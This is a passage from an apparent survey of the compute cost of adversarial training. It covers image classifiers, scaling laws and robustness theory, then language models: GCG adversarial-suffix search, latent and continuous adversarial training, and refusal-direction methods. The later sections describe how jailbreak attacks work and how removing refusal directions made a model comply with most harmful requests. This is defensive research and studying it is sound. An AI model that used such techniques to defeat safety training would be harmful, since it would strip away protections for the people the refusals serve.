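At a perturbation size of 4/255, the benefit of a second attack step depends on the network. Debenedetti and colleagues used a one-step attack to train XCiT, a family of vision transformers with a form of attention that needs less compute. Their largest model, XCiT-L12, had 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a model with less than half as many parameters had 45.24%. The larger model did slightly better under PGD-10, which suggests that its gradients had become less reliable and that PGD was overestimating its robustness. Retraining it with two steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

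They also measured how close a one-step attack came to the loss that PGD reached in 200 steps. The one-step attack came closer on their XCiT-S12 and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, than on a ResNet-50. An XCiT-S12 trained with the usual settings for vision transformers was much harder to attack in one step. Training choices unrelated to the attack therefore partly determine whether a weak attack is good enough.

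Singh and colleagues varied the number of attack steps. Their networks were a ConvNeXt-T with 29 million parameters and a ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, both of which used a few ordinary convolutions to process the image before the main layers. The next table compares the effect of extra steps with that of other changes, all measured on ImageNet with AutoAttack at 4/255. Compute follows the K + 1 rule.

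| Change | Adversarial training compute | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps instead of one, XCiT-L12 | × 1.5 | 3.8 points |
| Two steps instead of one, ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | × 1.5 | 1.1 points |
| Three steps instead of two, ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | × 1.33 | 0.7 points |
| Three steps instead of two, ConvNeXt-B, 250 epochs | × 1.33 | 0.14 points |
| 300 epochs instead of 50, ConvNeXt-T, two steps | × 6 | 2.0 points |
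| Lighter data augmentation, XCiT-S12 | Unchanged | 9.4 points |
| Stronger weight decay, XCiT-S12 | Unchanged | 3.0 points |
| Testing at 256×256 instead of 224×224, ConvNeXt-B | Unchanged | 1.2 points |

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping them or blending two together, and weight decay keeps the weights small. Changing these settings helped XCiT-S12 far more than extra attack steps helped either ConvNeXt. But lighter augmentation isn't always better. Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation helped their ConvNeXts when training started from an already trained classifier.

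The benefit of testing at a higher resolution is surprising, because a larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. For small perturbations, the extra detail outweighed the attacker's advantage. At 8/255, testing at 256×256 still helped slightly, but 288×288 and 320×320 were worse than the original size.

A third step doesn't seem worth the extra computation in these experiments. It gains 0.14 points, or seven of the 5,000 test images, which is well within the range of chance. The evidence for a second step is stronger but incomplete. Fifty epochs with two steps take as many passes as 75 epochs with one, but Singh and colleagues' comparison of training compute has no 75-epoch run. Training for longer with one step might have produced part of the 1.1-point gain.

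### Small pictures first

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduce computation by using smaller images and weaker attacks for most of training. Their method, AdvXL, first trains the network on 112×112 images with PGD-1, then more briefly on 224×224 images with PGD-3. In their ImageNet experiments, these stages lasted 200 and 20 epochs.

Shrinking the images loses less information than hiding parts of them. Training first on 112×112 images takes a quarter of the computation of full-size images and lowered a ViT-B's final robust accuracy by 2.0 points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three-quarters of the patches in full-size images saves the same amount of computation but lowered robust accuracy by 8.0 points.

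The next experiments vary the number of attack steps in one stage and keep the other stage at its default. Compute is relative to using one step in the same stage, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20 at 4/255.

| Stage | Steps | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 112×112 | 1 | 1.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| | 2 | 1.5 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| | 3 | 2.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
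| Fine-tuning, 224×224 | 1 | 1.0 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| | 2 | 1.5 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| | 3 | 2.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Extra attack steps during pre-training made no difference to robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. During fine-tuning, the second step added 1.7 points of robust accuracy and the third only 0.2. This is good evidence for using the stronger attack only late in training, at least for this network and budget. However, going from one fine-tuning step to three lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points while raising robust accuracy by 1.9.

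The higher resolution matters more than the stronger attack. Without fine-tuning, the network's robust accuracy was 39.3%. One-step fine-tuning at full size raised it to 50.6%. Of the 13.2 points gained with three-step fine-tuning, 11.3 therefore came from the larger images and extra epochs, and 1.9 from the two extra steps. Wang and colleagues also used the fine-tuning compute for longer pre-training instead, and report significantly worse results. Few studies in this area compare methods at equal compute.

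### A billion parameters and five billion images

AdvXL made it feasible to train ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, on about 1.3 billion images from the web. The images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each image to its caption, and the attack is designed to break that match. A frozen text network from earlier CLIP-style training converts the captions into vectors for comparison.

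This run departed from the default recipe. Pre-training used 5.12 billion examples at 84×84, with two attack steps. Fine-tuning then used 38.4 million examples at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336, with three attack steps. The model reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, which beat the previous record by 11.4 points in 2024. The smaller-scale experiments had found no benefit from a second attack step in pre-training, so they don't explain why this run used one.

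Wang and colleagues put the total compute at 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 16 times their figure for the previous best model. They appear to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, and to leave out the backward passes. Counting both, as for the CIFAR-10 classifiers earlier, gives a larger figure:

- An 84×84 image has 36 patches, so one forward pass through a billion weights takes about 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.
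- An update with two attack steps takes seven times that, or about 5.1 × 10¹¹.
- Pre-training on 5.12 billion examples takes about 2.6 × 10²¹.
- The two fine-tuning stages bring the total to about 2.9 × 10²¹.

That is only about twice the compute used for Bartoldson and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 model, even though the ImageNet model has nearly three times as many parameters and trained on ten times as many examples. The small pre-training images and the transformer's large patches help keep the total down.

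Wang and colleagues estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Their figure matches a run with three attack steps on 336×336 images. These images have 16 times as many patches as 84×84 ones, while a third step multiplies the number of passes by only 1.33, so nearly all of the saving comes from the lower resolution.

### Two steps in a vision-language model

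The choice of attack strength is less well supported in some work on models that combine vision and language. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained the vision encoder of InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model that answers questions about images and can reason at length before answering. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the training teaches it to keep these embeddings stable when the image is attacked.

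McDonald and colleagues used two PGD steps and batches of 24 images on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. They say they did so because the embeddings were large and they wanted to finish training efficiently. Both reasons are computational, and they report no comparison with a longer attack. Two steps look especially short because each step was 2/255, so the attack could move a pixel value by at most 4/255 from its starting point, while the budget for their main model was 12/255.

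Even so, on 200 attacked photographs, longer reasoning substantially improved the accuracy of the adversarially trained model but did little for the original. Other researchers had made those attacks in advance using different models, so the test shows resistance to attacks that transfer between models. It does not show how well the model would resist a strong attack that uses its own gradients, or how much robustness was lost by using only two steps.

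## Why robust training calls for larger models and more data

A faster attack reduces the computation for each training example, but robust networks also seem to need more parameters and more examples than ordinary networks for the same task. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of examples, and the attack multiplies that compute, by nine for ten-step TRADES. When a developer uses a larger network and dataset to gain robustness, the attack multiplies the added compute too.

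### Small networks collapse under strong attacks

An ordinary classifier only has to separate images of different classes, while a robust classifier also has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image on the right side of the boundary. A straight boundary that separates two images can still cut through their boxes, so a robust boundary may have to bend, and a network needs more neurons to produce the bends.

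Mądry and colleagues trained one convolutional design at several sizes on MNIST. Small networks that learned the digits well in ordinary training put every image in the same class after PGD training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, place the change at about 200,000 parameters, where robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% (chance level for ten digits) to roughly 90%. It reaches about 95% at 3 million parameters.

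### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more data, using a simple artificial dataset. Each example has d values and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The values are yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a list of d numbers of typical size 1 that the learner doesn't know. The noise has a standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). Leaving out constants, they proved three things:

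- One example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for at most 1% error under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of ε. (This applies for ε up to 1/4. Below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough.)
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error close to 50% under attack, which is no better than guessing.

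A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of yx over n examples. Each weight is then a signal of size about 1 plus noise of size about σ/√n. On a new example, the signal adds up to a score of about d, while the noise in the weights mostly cancels. An attack shifts each input value according to the sign of its weight, so the noise terms add up instead of canceling and lower the score by about εdσ/√n. To keep this below d, n must exceed ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

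The number of examples grows with d here only because the noise also grows with d. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise this way so that ordinary learning would stay equally easy at every d. With fixed noise, the same calculation gives a number that doesn't depend on d, so the theorem does not imply that larger images always need more training examples.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second dataset in which every value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network brought it close to the best robustness at the time against perturbations of up to 0.1.

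On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' WideResNet classified the training images almost perfectly under attack, but it classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%.

A later experiment changed the variety of training images but not the amount of training. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, for 1,000 epochs with ten-step TRADES. Trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it scored 56.9% under PGD-40. With images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, it scored 73.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The network and the attack were also the same, so the 16.7-point gain under PGD-40 came from the images. The gain might be smaller for a convolutional network, since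 transformers overfit small datasets more easily.

### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

Fitting n data points normally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly can take about nd. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 distance between two inputs. A low constant means that a small perturbation cannot change the output much. For a function f with p parameters, they showed that

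$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors". With p = n, the Lipschitz constant is at least about √d. Keeping it constant as d grows takes about nd parameters. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The function changes at a limited rate as its parameters change, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
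- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, with deviations that shrink as d grows.
- The labels contain some random noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, so it has memorised some of the noise.

The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L is so nearly constant that its chance of matching n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so for one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². This bound is close to the best possible, because a function with about nd parameters can store the d values and label of every training point and place a smooth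 bump at each one.

The main dispute is over isoperimetry, which real images may not satisfy. Without this assumption, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, could prove only a lower bound of √(n/p), which leaves open whether about n parameters are enough for arbitrary data. They point out that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, although nd is 154 million.

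Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, examines an intermediate case, where large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows. Bubeck and Sellke's bound still holds if p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger networks, the proven bound is weaker and requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit. The table applies the three bounds to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

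| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters for a smooth fit | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | nd | 154 million |
| Peter's weaker condition, p much larger than n | n√d/p | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Inputs lie in a bounded region | √(n/p) | n | 50,000 |

Bubeck and Sellke call applying their result to real data "highly speculative". Pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so d should be an effective dimension, which is hard to measure. For MNIST they take it to be between 15 and 150, which means a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiment became robust at somewhat smaller sizes, between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

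"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, but this figure is very uncertain. It is based on 14 million images, and using the usual training set of 1.28 million would cut the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that value, the usual training set would call for only about 50 million parameters.

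The theorem also concerns ℓ2 distance and the fit to the training data, whereas most experiments measure ℓ∞ robustness on test images. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network memorises noise could avoid the requirement. Training on hundreds of millions of generated images, each shown only once or twice, may also avoid it. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Peter cites work on a class of simple models that stay fragile at any size.

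### Ten times the compute for one or two points

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much robustness extra compute buys. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size from 36 to 266 million parameters, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the loss, the length of training and whether they added a million generated images. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve. AutoAttack accuracy grew in proportion to

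$$\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with the much faster growth that earlier researchers found for ordinary training, but did not run that comparison themselves. They also trained a second model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The most useful settings for this prediction were the generated data, the loss and the number of parameters, followed by the number of attack steps.

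The growth rate may be too pessimistic. Much of the extra compute went into larger networks and longer training on the same limited data, and networks trained with generated images improved faster as compute grew. Debenedetti and colleagues also couldn't reproduce a published result, reaching 59.92% with settings for which the original paper reported 63.58%. They trained each configuration only once.

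### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data. In more than 230 runs, they trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They measured the quality of the images by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. With N parameters and D training examples, the fitted test loss is

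$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. A larger network reduces the first term, and more data reduces the second. The third term remains even with unlimited parameters and data, and only better images can lower it.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.23), or about 20, times as many examples. Halving both terms takes about 366 times the compute, since compute is proportional to ND.

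Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The next table applies both fits to their largest run, with an FID of 1.65, and to hypothetical larger runs.

| | Parameters | Examples | FLOPs | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.70 | 74% |
| First two terms halved | 6.6 billion | 10 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.63 | 79% |
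| No limit on size or data | – | – | – | 0.56 | 84% |
| The same, with perfect images | – | – | – | 0.48 | 90% |

The largest run reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. AutoAttack usually gives a result about one point lower than this PGD attack, so the network did slightly better than the formula predicts. In the second row, 366 times the compute adds about five points, whereas the attack itself multiplies the compute by only nine. By this formula, ten times the compute would add about 2.4 points, which is better than Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate but still slow progress.

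The formula fits networks of at least 100 million parameters best. Smaller networks improved less than expected when trained on large, high-quality datasets, apparently because they lacked the capacity to use the extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the main fit, though including them changed the constants very little.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. By their formula, the most efficient run of that size would train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, since 10³⁰ FLOPs is about 4 billion times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formula.

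The ceiling near 90% is also uncertain, because it depends on the constant 0.48 and assumes that the linear relation between loss and accuracy holds well beyond the measured range. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to more of their runs and got a constant of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at about 87% under the same linear relation.

They explain the ceiling by arguing that some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. To test this, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network would have got a few hundred of these wrong even without the attack.

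The three people got about 64% of these images right on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

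This is good evidence that the benchmark contains some impossible questions, but weak evidence for a precise human limit:

- The study had only three people, all from the team that proposed the explanation.
- They did not label the 7,371 images that the network got right, so 90.46% assumes a perfect score on those.
- CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and can be hard to recognise without an attack. The three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong.
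- The attacks targeted one network. A different network would lead to different altered images, and perhaps a different number of invalid ones.

Invalid images could explain why accuracy would level off below 100%, but not why networks score so far below people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the average person's to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

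Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looked partly like a dog after a ten-step training attack. Training on such an image teaches the network to classify it as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often training attacks produce such images.

### Smaller networks with more training

For a fixed amount of compute, training a smaller network on more examples can work better than training a larger one. The previous record holder among standard WideResNets had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, it was too large for its training budget. With the same total compute, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many examples, and it scored 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation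 per use.

The best balance between network size and the number of examples depends on the quality of the data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that extra compute should go mostly into a larger network when training on the worst generated images, but that network size and the number of examples should grow at about the same rate when training on the best. Developers can also use a network half the optimal size and need only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

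Wu, Song and colleagues found a similar balance in vision transformers. The relative training times below come from their measured training speeds. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters.

| Network | Epochs | Relative training time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

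Training the smaller transformer for longer took slightly less time than training the larger one and gave slightly better robustness. The difference in robustness is only a third of a point between single runs, so it could be chance. The best result came from increasing both model size and training length.

The number of parameters needed for a given robustness also depends on the architecture. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 was more robust than the 267-million-parameter WideResNet, although it has a third as many parameters and each pass takes 44% less computation.

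### Records since 2024

The next improvement on Bartoldson and colleagues' record needed almost no extra training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a filter before each activation function in the already trained 366-million-parameter network. The filter replaces values close to their channel's average with that average, which blocks many of the small changes that an attack relies on. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. The same gain from a larger model and more data would take about four times the compute, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. However, the filter has a gradient of zero near the average, which could weaken every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack.

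This network ranks first on the RobustBench list in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, where none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models dates from after 2024.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a higher figure, 76.11%, for a WideResNet-28-4, which has about 6 million parameters. This is not strong evidence against the need for large networks, because the figure isn't comparable with the others. Their method adds fresh random noise to every image before classifying it, and they tested it with a modified AutoAttack that uses two gradient-based attacks.

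The noise makes the gradient point in a nearly unrelated direction on each pass, so an attack has to average many passes. When Ye, Wang and Zhou removed the noise and the image filter that follows it, accuracy fell to 37.38%, below the original network's 46.99%. With only the filter removed, accuracy fell as the attack averaged more passes. The complete system was more robust, including against attacks that don't use gradients, but its 76.11% accuracy may partly reflect how hard the gradients are to estimate.

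Size also seems to help ordinary networks against a different kind of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images visibly altered with, for example, geometric masks, blurring and artistic styles. On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, but only 3.2 points lower for models trained on ten times as many images. Larger models tended to have larger training sets, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. They also don't apply to small perturbations chosen with gradients.

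As language models grow, adversarial training may require less compute relative to the original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for a set of spam classifiers, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew more slowly than the compute used for the original training.

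## Adversarial training of language models

A language model's input is a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change it in small steps along the gradient, as they can with pixel values. A strong attack on text can therefore take hundreds of times as many passes through the network as one on an image. Many recent methods avoid this by attacking the numbers the model computes from the text during training, instead of the text itself.

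The perturbation budget also means something different for text, because any change to a word is visible. In the experiments below, the budget is usually the number of tokens an attacker may add, often ten at the end of the text. For a text classifier, an adversarial example is a text whose added tokens change the model's label but not the correct label. For a chat model, it is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to help with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

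### Searching over tokens

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token strings, so an attacker can't try them all. Gradients still help, because the model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A backward pass computes how the loss responds to small changes in those numbers, which the attacker can use to estimate how the loss would change under each of the 500,000 possible single-token replacements.

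Gradient-based estimates of a token replacement's effect are often wrong, because the replacement moves the token's embedding a long way in one step. The attack can therefore use the gradient to find promising replacements, but it has to test each one with a forward pass.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used a standard attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and tested 128 candidates per iteration. Including the gradient computation, each iteration takes about as much computation as 130 forward passes. The longest attacks they used in training ran for 64 iterations, so generating one example took the equivalent of about 8,300 forward passes, compared with 20 for PGD-10 on an image.

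The delay is smaller than this suggests, because GPUs can test all the candidates in an iteration at once, and only the 64 iterations have to run in order. When the added tokens come at the end, software can also save arithmetic by storing the model's intermediate values for the earlier text and reusing them for every candidate. Howe and colleagues found that attacks at the start of the text required much more computation because they interfere with this reuse.

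### How the cost grows with the model

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers from two families of language models. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and all started from models pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. The adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched.

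Size alone did not reliably make these classifiers robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, favouring attacks that were recent or still caused a high loss. The number of attack iterations rose from 8 to 64 over the run. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

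Almost all the computation went into searching for attacks. At an average of 36 iterations, attacking 200 examples takes about 940,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000. Reusing old attacks from the pool therefore saves a great deal of computation.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more FLOPs, because each pass took more computation. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, Jeremy Canale used the same data to measure this relationship for eight Pythia classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For spam detection, the compute needed to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack down to 10% grew as

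$$N^{0.60}$$

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training, including the search. It needed only about 40% as many training examples, which partly made up for the tenfold increase in computation per pass.

Pretraining, the original training on general text, took ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large. Adversarial training therefore became relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponent was lower on the other three tasks:

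| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Judging film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

These exponents may be too low. To keep total compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest models and as few as five for the largest. The attack therefore strengthened more slowly for small models, which may have made them take longer to reach the target and use more compute. The four smallest models all had the same schedule, but Canale's estimate for them alone has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the differing schedules lowered the exponents.

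### Attackers gain more from extra compute

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If both sides doubled their compute, the attack would therefore succeed more often.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The two amounts are not directly comparable, though, because the attacker's compute goes toward a single input, while the developer trains once and protects the model on every later input.

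Training on a weaker attack was much less effective. Howe and colleagues also trained models on random ten-token strings, trying a maximum of between 1,024 and 2,048 strings per example. Each try takes one forward pass, so this search used up to about a third as many passes as GCG training. In Canale's analysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Token choices based on the gradient are often wrong, but they are far better than random guesses.

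Even training on GCG did not protect models against added tokens at every position. All the training attacks put their tokens at the end of the text. Large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through, but no model was reliably robust when they came at the start.

### Attacking the numbers inside the model

Embeddings are numbers, so PGD can change them gradually, as it does pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for a small change to the embeddings that raises the loss, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same with activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Neither method has to test candidate tokens, and each attack step takes at most as much computation as two forward passes.

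LAT's backward passes can also stop at the layer under attack. He and colleagues attacked an early layer of a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so each backward pass covered only about 27 layers.

He and colleagues compared both methods with Howe and colleagues' training on discrete attacks, which they call R2D2 after a similar method from 2024. The next table shows how often GCG fooled each film-review classifier. The compute figures are relative to ordinary training and come from their FLOP estimates.

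| Training | Compute | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 35 to 163 | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| CAT | 8 | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| LAT | 7 | 2% | 10% | 14% |

R2D2's relative cost was highest for Llama, partly because its smaller batches spread each round's search over half as many training examples.

LAT was the most robust on all three models and used between a fifth and a twentieth of R2D2's compute. Discrete attacks may be no worse to train on when compute is plentiful, because He and colleagues ran R2D2 for only four to seven rounds and acknowledge that it might improve with more. They also tested robustness with only ten GCG iterations on 100 examples, while Howe and colleagues used 128 iterations on 500. The figures are therefore good evidence about robustness per unit of compute, but not about the best robustness that each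 method can reach.

### Searching on a stand-in model

The search for perturbations still takes most of the computation in LAT. He et al. reduce this computation by running PGD on a smaller model, then applying the resulting perturbation to the full model for the weight update. They make the smaller model by removing a quarter of the neurons from the full model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

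This works only if a perturbation that raises the stand-in's loss also raises the full model's, so the choice of neurons matters. He and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove the neurons with the lowest scores. These are the results for the Pythia film-review classifier:

| Neurons removed from the stand-in | GCG success rate after training |
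|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, lowest scores | 33% |
| 25%, at random | 95% |
| 50%, lowest scores | 89% |
| 75%, lowest scores | 95% |

When the stand-in was missing the wrong neurons, training provided almost no protection. The perturbations found on it no longer worked against the full model, so the model learned little from them. This is like training on any other weak attack, except that the attack looks strong on the stand-in.

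He and colleagues report that removing the lowest-scoring quarter cut training compute by about 20%. That seems slightly too high, since MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and a quarter of two-thirds is only a sixth.

The method also freezes the original model and trains only a small correction to its activations, which shortens the backward pass in the weight update. With both changes, training took 16% to 41% less computation than LAT, depending on the model. The measured time per step fell by 32% for Pythia and 13% for Qwen. Robustness also fell, and GCG succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 33% on Pythia.

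### Replacing the search with a known direction

Another group of methods drops the per-example search. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier finding that chat models seem to represent harmfulness along one main direction in their activations. The average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests estimates this refusal direction.

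Yu and colleagues found that four very different jailbreak methods all shifted activations away from refusal along this direction. When they restored the original component along it, all four attacks largely stopped working. Their training method, ReFAT, therefore removes this component from the activations for harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT needs no PGD steps, because it estimates the direction from forward passes on sample requests and removes the component with a few vector operations.

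A model trained to refuse without one direction may simply come to rely on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by repeating the process for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that the current model uses to refuse, remove it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without any of them. Finding a direction takes some optimisation, but only once per round instead of once per example.

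To test whether removing the earlier directions matters, they trained another Llama model with only the newest direction removed in each round. When they later removed all ten directions at once, the new model complied with 97% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the model trained with cumulative removal. Training against one direction at a time had taught the new model several ways to refuse, but they were not independent of one another.

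### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

A model trained to resist small changes in its activations may still be vulnerable to changes in text. An attack that adds ten tokens introduces new embeddings rather than slightly changing the existing ones, so the perturbations used in CAT and LAT training may not cover it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the training also protects against text attacks.

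The clearest failure comes from He and colleagues' July 2026 paper, on the password-matching task. These are the GCG success rates for Pythia-1.4B on that task and on spam detection:

| Training | Spam detection | Password matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 92% |
| R2D2 | 11% | 4% |
| LAT | 29% | 88% |
| Stand-in model with small correction | 8% | 52% |

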